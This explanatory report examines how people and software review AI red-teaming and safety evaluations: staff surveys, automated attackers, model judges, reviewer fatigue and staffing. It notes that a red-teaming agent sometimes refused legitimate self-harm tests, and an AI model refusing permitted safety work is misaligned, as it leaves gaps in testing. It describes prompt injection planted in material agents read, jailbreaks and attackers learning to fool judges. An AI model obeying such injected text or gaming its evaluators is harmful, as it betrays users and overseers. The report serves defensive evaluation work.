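Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as a precaution. Its employees disagreed about how much the model raised their productivity, with estimates ranging from 30% to 700%.

METR writes in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest-risk answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five was the employee whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no".

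METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the messages and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. But following up only the worrying answers can bias the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose two of the five worried employees and two of the 11 reassured ones had misread the question. Anthropic would have corrected only the first two, so the number of worried employees would have dropped from five to three, even though the correct number was still five.

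This evidence isn't enough to establish groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to set doubts aside to stay united. Employees may have changed their answers because they gave in to colleagues or because they had misread the question.

The survey would have been weak evidence even if all 16 employees had agreed from the start. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. Employees were also told, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. If 17% of a large staff thought the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

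The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey, but thought it was right to release the model and that other companies had worse procedures. METR expected Anthropic to clarify in its risk report that one employee had not answered directly, and dropped that objection from an updated version of its review, but kept its objections to the survey's wording and answer options. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but removed nothing.

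At Anthropic, an Alignment Stress Testing team also reviews and criticises the evidence about a model's abilities before the chief executive and another senior official make the decision. This makes it more likely that someone will look for weaknesses in the argument. The team resembles a devil's advocate, who must argue against whatever the group favours, except that the team is free to agree.

A sincere objection is evidence in itself, but a devil's advocate would have objected anyway, so their objection is only as good as the argument behind it. Say a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and one of its reviewers objects to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If that reviewer objects, the chance rises to 40% before anyone hears the reasons. If a devil's advocate objects to every model, the chance stays at 10% until they offer a convincing argument.

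The five employees' first answers were sincere, so they were worth keeping even if some came from a misunderstanding. Anthropic could have published them beside the final answers and asked all 16 respondents the same follow-up questions. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "<1%" option or freedom to enter any percentage. Percentages would have let readers see whether the staff were nearly certain or almost evenly split.

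## Whether automation removes human error or moves it

Someone still has to decide which of the software's results to believe, even if automating the work removes most of the errors described so far.

### 674 attacks in about three hours

Dreadnode, a security company, has built an agent that takes a goal in plain English, chooses and runs attacks, and reports the results. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested it on Llama Scout, a mid-sized model that Meta released in April 2025. The agent pursued 68 goals, such as obtaining ransomware or a biased job description, and made 674 attacks in about three hours. The paper reports a success rate of 85%, and the operator wrote no code.

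The 85% success rate seems to include many refusals. Of the 674 attacks in the researchers' breakdown, 401 fully succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 253 were refused, which gives a success rate of 62% at most. The 85% figure matches the 573 results that the system recorded as findings. It rated 421 of these as medium severity or worse, the same number as the full and partial successes combined. It rated the other 152 as low severity, and these were probably answers that it had also labelled as refusals.

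Dheekonda and colleagues say that such work used to take weeks, but they did not time experts on the same goals. The three hours covered three types of attack and two broad kinds of harm, and the researchers expect a full assessment to take days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that a high success rate on Llama Scout is weak evidence about today's leading models.

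The agent also sometimes refuses to work. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model behind it can mistake a legitimate test for a harmful request, especially when the test involves self-harm or weapons of mass destruction, so Dreadnode used a more compliant model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An agent that refuses to test for self-harm would leave the same gap in coverage as Anthropic's crowdworkers, who wrote relatively few attacks about it.

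The agent saved its operator a lot of typing, but at five minutes each, its 573 findings would take a person about 48 hours to check, sixteen times as long as the agent took to produce them.

### What software and people each find

In an earlier Dreadnode study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 1,674 users attempted 30 challenges, such as making a protected model reveal a secret. When users automated at least part of an attack, they solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand.

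Much of this advantage may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones 8. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded. Across the study, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, a session of 8 attempts would have a 15% chance of success, and a session of 472 would almost always succeed. Software could therefore succeed more often than people even if its attempts were no better, because people become less willing to continue as they tire.

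How the researchers sorted sessions may also have exaggerated the gap. They first classed any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who typed three messages and lost interest would count as a manual failure. The same rule would class a very quick success as manual, which helps explain why successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes.

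They recommend combining human ideas with automated execution. Yet users who mixed the two solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used automation alone. This is not good evidence against mixing, because people may have mixed methods mainly on challenges where their first approach had failed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people and software on the same 29 tasks. The tasks tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry, so that the agent follows it without the user's consent. More than 500 people competed, and on each task at least one of them succeeded. An automated search succeeded on 69% of the tasks, with up to 800 tries at each.

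Comparing a crowd with a single run of a search program favours the crowd. Only three people attempted all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two tasks more than the search, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done much better than one. If each run had a 69% chance of success on every task, two runs would together succeed on 90% of them, though the tasks the first run failed would probably be harder than average for the second.

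Software has since improved at this kind of attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human red-teamers did. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside models learning to resist it, so it had to keep finding new attacks. An outside comparison would be more convincing, because OpenAI made both the attacker and the target. Still, claims from 2025 that people are better at prompt injection now look out of date.

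Software with a higher success rate than people may still miss attacks that they find. It can also find attacks that they don't. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural but highly effective attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for a web-browsing agent. Dataconomy quotes OpenAI as saying that this attacker used strategies that did not appear in the company's human red-teaming campaign.

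Other automated attackers have produced less original attacks. According to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the successful attacks found by earlier ones covered only a narrow range of meanings. Nasr and colleagues looked briefly at what their search produced and saw no completely new strategy. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends on context, and new kinds of system with little history of attacks. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it comes from an experienced builder with a reason to claim the opposite.

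Some of the difference may come from the instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people tend to focus on a particular field and often state the expertise required, while instructions for software tend to target harm in general. If a pharmacist finds a dangerous dosage error that an agent misses, the reason may be that the pharmacist had more specific instructions.

### When a model is the judge

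The Dreadnode agent made 7,727 attempts in three hours. A person judging them as they arrived would have had 1.4 seconds for each, so an automated attacker needs an automated judge, usually another language model.

Model judges can overrate attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that a judge may score an answer full of safety warnings as a complete success when the target only partly complied. In their study, the same model wrote the attacks and judged the answers. If that model misjudges what makes a recipe dangerous, it may try to elicit harmless recipes and then report them as safety failures.

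An automated attacker learns from the judge's scores, so it may learn to fool the judge instead of making the target misbehave. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for this reason. In their competition, people also ruled on appeals when the automatic scoring went wrong. Appeals alone would correct only successful attacks wrongly scored as failures, since competitors have no reason to appeal a success they didn't earn.

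In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one automated tester reported 26 findings in a three-minute run. Only five were real attacks, all of the same type. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than two hours. Two good judges can also disagree. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* used two models to decide which sessions were automated. One flagged 580 sessions and the other 881, so they disagreed about at least 301.

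Teams can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, but the labels contain errors too. Suppose a judge never makes a mistake, and the rested reviewer from the first example labels the same 1,000 transcripts. Only 18 of the reviewer's 67 flags were right, so the perfect judge has a hit rate of 27% when measured against those labels, and its κ with the reviewer is about 0.40.

If the tired reviewer provides the labels instead, there are only 35 flags, 15 of them right, and the judge's apparent hit rate rises to 43%. The judge is the same, but it looks better because the tired reviewer raised fewer false alarms. The opposite problem arises when a developer trains a judge on one reviewer's labels, because the judge may copy the reviewer's mistakes and appear almost perfect.

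Specialists could settle the matter by examining the 51 transcripts on which the perfect judge and the rested reviewer disagree. They should also read a random sample of the rest, in case the judge and the reviewer make the same mistakes.

Errors in the labels matter even more when a team uses a judge to estimate how often a model fails. If p is the true share of failures, the share that the judge flags is

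q = pH + (1 − p)F

and solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (H − F)

If the judge flags 7% of transcripts, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, the model fails in about 2.4% of transcripts. If the false alarm rate is really 0.06, the model fails in about 1.2%. A few careless labels in the sample used to measure the false alarm rate could therefore double or halve the estimate.

### Looking without seeing

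People may check less carefully because a machine has already checked, which psychologists call automation complacency. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for this in an experiment with 42 students, who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches and other defects. Half the students worked alone. The others believed a robot arm had already inspected each board, and saw red marks where it had found a defect.

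The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed five on the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students who worked alone found 4.2. The two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about as much of it, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but took in less of what they saw.

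Earlier studies found similar behaviour in other settings. In one, people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed an error and still missed the error. In another, most pilots looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If transcript reviewers do the same, a log of them scrolling through every page at a sensible speed won't prove that they were paying attention.

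The evidence from the circuit boards is only suggestive. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, apparently for a test in the direction they had predicted. By their test statistic, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The result may also reflect people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Students with the robot had seen 240 boards without a single unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. A third group, working alone on boards with very few defects, would help separate the effect of rarity from that of working with the robot.

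Even with some complacency, the students did far better with the robot than without it. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects in the experiment. If students left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, each student-robot pair caught about 98% of the defects, whereas students working alone caught about 80%. But students working with the robot missed 1.7 of the five defects it had missed, about twice the 0.8 that fully attentive students would have missed.

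### What is left for people

An automated judge that catches most failures leaves human reviewers with two very different piles of transcripts, those it flagged and those it did not. Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a real failure, and a judge with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05.

| | Transcripts the judge flags | Transcripts the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
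| Total | 585 | 9,415 |
| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Share that are failures | 15% | 0.1% |

The flagged transcripts create a problem that network security analysts call alert overload, when software raises more warnings than people have time to investigate. Reading all 585 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 49 hours. A team with 16 hours could read about a third of them and, if it chose at random, would confirm about 30 real failures. The judge would still have a hit rate of 90%, but the team would act on only 30% of the failures.

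Help Net Security makes a related point about Dreadnode's dashboard, which showed 232 critical findings with automatic compliance tags. A manager could easily mistake the dashboard for security, but someone still has to decide which findings are real and which to fix. The flagged material may also be the most upsetting, so a reviewer who works on it all day could read less text overall but see more distressing material than before.

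Reviewing the transcripts that the judge passed is dull work. A reviewer would have to read about 940 of them to find one failure, and would know that the judge had already cleared them all. The rarity of failures and the reviewer's complacency would both make that failure easy to miss.

The remaining cases can also be harder. Suppose 90 of every 100 cases are easy and take a minute each, and the other ten take ten minutes each. A reviewer can judge 100 mixed cases in a little over three hours. If software takes over the easy ones and the manager keeps the quota at 100, the reviewer needs almost 17 hours. Agreement will also fall. If two reviewers agree on 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, they agree on 95% of the mixture but only 70% of the hard cases that remain. A manager who looked only at the trend might conclude that the reviewers had become tired or careless.

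Attack writers face a similar change. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training its products, and reports that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best product from four months earlier. As developers fix the faults that software finds, a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones it can't find. Human testers will then succeed less often, even if they are just as skilled.

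An AI agent may ask its human supervisor for permission before a risky step, such as deleting a file, and the supervisor can get into the habit of approving every request. If the agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful, the supervisor will see a harmful one about every 50 working days. Until then, a supervisor who approves every request without reading it will have the same record as one who reads each request in full.

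Approval times can reveal the worst cases, because nobody can read a long command in half a second. A slow approval is weak evidence of careful review, as the circuit-board experiment suggests. Planting an occasional request that the supervisor should refuse would be more informative. The team could also let the agent carry out plainly harmless steps without asking. If this removed 95% of the requests and none of the harmful ones, one in 250 of the remaining requests would be harmful, and the supervisor would have only five to read each day. Errors would then depend more on whoever wrote the list of harmless steps.

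### Judging before or after the machine

A team can reduce complacency by having reviewers give a verdict before they see the automated judge's. In Dreadnode's system, operators instead start from the judge's classification and can overrule it, and the success rates then update automatically. Dheekonda and colleagues call the corrected results "expert-reviewed ground truth", but an expert who has already seen a score of 1.0 may find it harder to call the answer harmless. Corrections made this way are therefore a poor test of the judge's accuracy.

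Reviewers who judge first give up the machine's help. An automated judge that points to one suspicious command on page 400 of a transcript can save a reviewer hours, and without it the reviewer might never find the command. Reading all 10,000 transcripts independently, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours.

A method that takes less reviewing is to mix the 585 flagged transcripts with 585 randomly chosen ones that the judge passed, and hide the judge's verdicts so that reviewers can't rely on them. Failures would make up almost 8% of this queue, so reviewers would see them fairly often. After a reviewer records a verdict, the software could show the judge's verdict and evidence and let the reviewer revise their own. Keeping both the first and final verdicts would show how often seeing the judge's verdict corrected a reviewer's mistake and how often it caused one.

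The mixed queue would give only a rough estimate of how many failures the judge misses. Even if reviewers found no failures among the 585 passed transcripts in the queue, and missed none themselves, the true failure rate among passed transcripts could be as high as 0.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). That would be about 48 failures among the 9,415 transcripts the judge passed. A team that needs more certainty has to read more passed transcripts or test the judge with planted failures.

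People who write attacks can also start before the automated tools do. Testers who begin with 573 automated findings may fall back on them, as participants at the DEF CON event did with their list of harms. They could instead spend the first day on their own ideas, then give the promising ones to software that tries several hundred variations of each overnight.

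## How reviews are scheduled and staffed

Once a team has chosen which transcripts people should read, it has to decide how many readers to hire and how long they should work at a stretch. Companies publish little about how they do this, though public events have left better records. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop acknowledged that AI red teaming had no best practices, and CSET thinks the secrecy of company testing makes it harder to develop any.

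### Fifty minutes at a laptop

At the 2023 DEF CON exercise, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops over two and a half days, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could, such as getting a model to describe a made-up ocean as real.

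The 50-minute limit was probably set more because of the queue than because of fatigue. About 2,500 people lined up on the opening day, and seating them all would have taken about 16 rounds, or more than 13 hours. If every participant used the full 50 minutes, the event produced about 1,870 hours of testing, most of a working year for one person, without anyone sitting long enough to get very tired.

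But 50 minutes is also a short time to learn. The average participant had about eight conversations with the models, at six minutes each. A security researcher with 20 years' experience of hacking contests, quoted in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, was often stumped. He might have done better in a second session, since the chatbot annotators described earlier all worked faster in their second 25 minutes than in their first.

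The organisers also needed judges, and judging could be difficult. When one participant got a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions, the judges disagreed about whether the model had failed the test for demeaning a group of people. Settling a dispute like that can take longer than writing the attack.

### When the judges are the bottleneck

At the next year's event at DEF CON, 495 participants submitted 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). One panel judged them all over two days. If it sat for eight hours a day, it had an average of about five minutes per report, although McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review.

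The panel coped by checking reports in stages and giving a full review only to those that passed the quicker checks. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. Panel members also acted as a help desk, explaining to participants what a good report looked like. This took time, but some participants learned to write much better reports. One security engineer started by submitting single prompts that produced a harmful answer. He later submitted evidence of systematic failures, which earned him most of his $2,350 in prizes.

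The panel also changed its rules during the event. At first it wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, but on the first day it began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and reserved $500 for systematic failures. So many participants then submitted single jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards, often by hiding what the user wants) that the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the day. Someone who saw only the verdicts might notice that the panel was stricter on the second day and conclude that its members were tired. A team studying fatigue in its own reviewers therefore needs to record when the instructions changed.

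Even a small red teaming event can need many judges. The rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile industry's trade association, provide for three or four 25-minute sessions with 20 to 30 participants in each. Three randomly assigned judges review every submission, and two of them must approve it. If 25 participants each submitted four attacks in a session, the judges would have to give 300 verdicts. At a minute each, the verdicts would take five hours in total, so 12 judges would have to work without a pause to keep up with the 25-minute session.

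Submissions have overwhelmed some standing programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the open-source project curl closed its programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne paused another programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, because it could not keep up with the volume. If 5% of reports are confirmed and each report takes half an hour to review, reviewers spend ten hours for every real flaw they confirm.

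A team with a long queue of claimed attacks could gain more from hiring one engineer who can rerun them than from hiring several more people to read the reports. In the same research, more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to find objections, unanimously endorsed a flaw that did not exist. A single practical test then disproved it.

### Teams in companies and government

Developers use outsiders partly because their own teams are too small or too alike. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop in 2023. He said Anthropic had a large team working on evaluations but still needed people with different backgrounds. Language can be another reason. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in late 2024 a Singapore government agency recruited over 350 people in nine countries to test four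 models for bias in English and regional languages.

Figures for company teams are harder to find. The Chinese interviews described earlier mention red teams of four and six people, but team size doesn't indicate how long anyone worked without a break.

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. They also research subjects such as persuasion and alignment, so the number who attack models must be smaller. According to The Indian Express, most of its staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that many plan to leave after a few years. If half of a ten-person red team left each year and each newcomer took three months to become fully useful, the team would lose up to 15 months of work a year.

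Other institutes are more limited by money. The British government has backed its institute with £360 million, while the American equivalent was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks, but still wide.

### What official guides recommend

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an exercise into 15 steps, from the decision to launch it to a follow-up on the repairs. It recommends that the red team include someone who plans and carries out attacks, along with experts on the system and its field, such as doctors or pharmacists for a medical chatbot. Testers who find a critical weakness should report it at once, before the final report. These are recommendations, so they don't show how Japanese companies actually staff their tests.

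In the main part of the guide, AISI Japan also says that the attacker must be independent of the manager responsible for developing the system. But that manager secures the budget, assigns the staff and considers how testing will affect the release date. A manager who wants to release on time could therefore leave the attacker independent but allow too few days for testing. A senior executive already has to approve the exercise, so a company could have that executive set the testers' hours.

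AISI Japan recommends deciding beforehand how many times to repeat each attack, because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. If an attack works 10% of the time, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester with 50 such attacks would need 1,450 attempts, so software should run them instead.

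The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, gives a figure for time. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET explains that companies can choose whether to sign the code, but regulators will assume that those who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act.

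Companies that sign the Code agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most serious risks and methods. None of the outside testing periods listed earlier was that long, but several ended before the Code appeared, and outside teams can prepare some tests before they receive a model.

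The Code also lists qualifications that evaluators might have, such as a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method they developed, or three years' work in the field. This expertise should help a team recognise a dangerous laboratory protocol, but experts can still lose concentration. The appendix on evaluation teams requires "adequate staffing" without giving a headcount, a limit on hours or a schedule of breaks. When a company hires outside evaluators, it may rely on their assurance that they have enough people. Evaluators who want the contract have a reason to give that assurance, so the company could ask to see the calculation behind it.

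Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified after an early search. If they can't find anyone, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. To reduce bias in human labels, the Code suggests blinding (hiding information that could sway a reviewer) or reporting how often reviewers agree. Blinding is more useful for accuracy, because reviewers who share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

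### How many reviewers a job needs

Suppose two people independently read each of 6,000 transcripts, and each reading takes four minutes. That makes 12,000 readings, or 800 hours. If each reviewer reads for four hours a day and spends the rest of the day on other work, the job takes 200 person-days, so the team needs 20 reviewers to finish in ten working days.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

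| Assumptions | Hours | Reviewers for 10 days | Reviewers for 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 800 | 20 | 10 |
| Seven reading hours a day | 800 | 12 | 6 |
| One reader per transcript | 400 | 10 | 5 |
| Ten minutes per transcript | 2,000 | 50 | 25 |
| As above, plus 300 planted failures and 300 disputes | 890 | 23 | 12 |

In the last row, two people read each planted failure at the usual speed and a third spends ten minutes on each dispute. No row allows for illness or training. If every reviewer needed a day of training first, the basic job would take 23 reviewers in the ten-day window and 11 in the 20-day one, so the larger team would spend about twice as many days on training. But a small team loses more when someone falls ill, and its members have more time to diverge in their standards, as the students who labelled tweets may have done.

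The four-hour limit adds more to the cost than any other assumption except the reading time, and no study described so far establishes it. If a manager pays reviewers for eight-hour days and has no other useful work for them, 800 hours of reading would take 1,600 paid hours. With a seven-hour limit, it would take about 914. But reviewers can spend the rest of the day writing up failures, settling disputes or devising their own attacks, and if the team needs that work done anyway, the lower limit costs much less.

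The Code's 20 business days may not all be available for reading. A team that spent five days designing and debugging tests, three running them and two writing the report would have ten left for reading. According to the table, it would then need 20 reviewers for the basic job.

### Breaks, shorter sessions and rotation

A break gives a reviewer's attention time to recover. Breaks helped Mackworth's observers but made little difference to the Swedish nurses, so they may help more when a task is monotonous than when a different person calls every few minutes.

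Ten minutes of rest in every hour cuts reading time by a sixth, so a reviewer who takes four minutes per transcript reads 12.5 an hour instead of 15. If breaks raised the hit rate from 75% to 90%, the rate of the rested reviewer in the first example, the team would find as many failures per paid hour as before, because 0.90 × 5/6 is 0.75. With a smaller improvement, it would find fewer.

This calculation applies to a team that can't read everything and would spend the extra time on more transcripts. If a team has to read all 6,000, breaks would raise its paid time from 800 hours to 960, but reviewers would be more alert. The extra 160 hours may be worth paying for when a release decision depends on rare failures. In either case, the company should pay for the breaks. Reviewers who earn a fixed amount per transcript lose money by resting, so they have a reason to skip breaks when they are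 most tired.

Limiting session length keeps reviewers from working past the point where they can pay attention, but the evidence for any particular limit is weak. The airport screeners who chose when to stop did as well as those on fixed 20-minute sessions, so a reviewer's own judgement may be good enough, at least when the job lets them stop when they choose.

Very short sessions can also waste effort. If a reviewer needs five minutes to recall what was happening in a long transcript, 30-minute sessions lose about 17% of the time, while two-hour sessions lose about 4%. A team could reduce the loss by asking reviewers to stop at the end of a transcript instead of after a fixed time. For transcripts that take hours, reviewers could stop at a natural break in the agent's work and leave themselves a note.

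Rotation moves people between tasks or kinds of material. It relieves monotony and keeps anyone from handling upsetting material every day. Moderators' survey answers suggest that avoiding daily exposure may protect them. Rotating reviewers across models also makes comparisons between the models fairer. If a strict reviewer judges only one model and a lenient reviewer judges only another, the first model will look worse even if both are equally safe. GSMA's contest avoids this problem by having every participant attack every model.

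The order in which people attack the models also affects the results. If everyone attacked the same model last, they would be more practised but also more tired by then. Starting equal groups on different models solves this problem.

The drawback of rotation is that reviewers have to learn more than one set of instructions. Someone who switches from reviewing self-harm content to reviewing cyberattacks each afternoon may never see enough of either to recognise the subtle cases. Rotating people weekly between two related subjects would give them some variety without making them switch to an unrelated subject every day.

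### The price of planted failures

Planted failures are the only one of these tools that a team can use to check whether the others are working, though they don't give reviewers any rest. In the staffing example, mixing 300 of them into the 6,000 transcripts would add 40 hours of reading. Making them could take an expert another 150 hours, at half an hour each, but the team could reuse them with reviewers who hadn't seen them before.

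With 20 reviewers, each would read about 30 planted failures. Their 600 verdicts would be enough to estimate the team's average hit rate to within about three percentage points, but each person's result would be much less precise. A reviewer who caught 24 of 30 failures would have a measured hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Sacking or rewarding reviewers based on these results would mostly punish or reward them for luck.

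A team can also use planted failures to check whether a second reader catches much that the first one misses. With the miss rates in the earlier table, two readers would both miss about 12 of the 300 if their misses were unrelated, and about 33 if they tended to miss the same failures. If the team finds that both miss about 33, it could drop the second readings and save 400 hours, or assign those readings to people with different training.

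### Shorter shifts and more handovers

Limits on working hours keep people from working the late hours when the radiologists described earlier made the most major errors. But shorter shifts mean more handovers, and someone may forget to pass on an important detail. Hospitals face this trade-off whenever they shorten doctors' shifts, because more patients are passed to another doctor partway through treatment.

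A reviewer can usually finish reading a saved transcript within a shift, but some live agent runs last longer than any reasonable shift, so the people watching them have to hand over to someone else. Suppose a run takes 34 hours, as the longest in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents did, and the agent does something odd early on that makes sense only in light of what it does at the end. If there is a 5% chance of losing this clue at each handover, shorter shifts make the loss more likely because they require more handovers.

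| Length of shift | Handovers in 34 hours | Chance of losing the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 | 10% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 19% |
| 4 hours | 8 | 34% |

To recognise the failure, the last person on duty needs both the clue and enough concentration to use it. If people on four-hour shifts recognise 90% of such failures when they have the clue, and people on twelve-hour shifts recognise 75%, the team on short shifts would catch 60% of failures (0.90 × 0.95⁸). The team on long shifts would catch 68% (0.75 × 0.95²), despite being more tired.

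A better handover would reverse the result: if a written log cut the chance of losing the clue from 5% to 1% per handover, the short shifts would catch 83% and the long ones 74%. A company that shortens its shifts should therefore set aside time for handovers. A half-hour overlap adds about 6% to the cost of an eight-hour shift and 12.5% to the cost of a four-hour one. The person leaving could use it to go through the log with the person arriving, including anything odd that hasn't yet led to trouble.

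If the first reviewer writes in the log that the agent seems harmless, the next may stop looking for signs that it isn't. It would be safer to record only what the agent did, and add the first reviewer's opinion after the next reviewer has formed their own.

### A trial of session length

A team could run a randomised trial during an ordinary review to measure how quickly its own reviewers lose accuracy, which these sums cannot show. Each reviewer would spend a week on each of two schedules. One would have four one-hour reading sessions a day with three 20-minute breaks, and the other would have two two-hour sessions a day with a one-hour break. Both schedules contain four hours of reading and one hour of rest, so a difference in accuracy would come from how the day is divided. The order of the schedules would be randomised for each reviewer, so that practice and drifting standards would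 affect both about equally.

The team would plant failures at random positions in the queue and record each verdict and its time. If long sessions tire reviewers, they should do about equally well in the first hour of either kind of session and worse in the second hour of the long ones. If they do worse throughout the long-session week, they may dislike the schedule instead. Reviewers will know which schedule they are on and might try harder on the one they prefer, so the team could ask for their preferences beforehand.

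In the staffing example, 300 planted failures are each read twice, which would give about 300 verdicts for each schedule. That would usually be enough to detect a drop in the hit rate from 90% to about 82%. Detecting a drop to 85% takes nearly 700 verdicts per schedule, as mentioned earlier, so the team would have to combine the results of three such reviews. These figures assume the verdicts are independent, which is only roughly true when the same people give many of them.

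As in the first example, false alarms would be easier to study than misses. With almost 6,000 readings of harmless transcripts on each schedule, the trial could detect a fall in the false alarm rate from 5% to about 4%.

The team should decide in advance what result would change its schedule. One-hour sessions cost nothing extra in this trial because they only divide the same rest differently, so even a small benefit would justify them. If the team later wanted to add rest, it could test that separately and compare the failures found with the hours paid.
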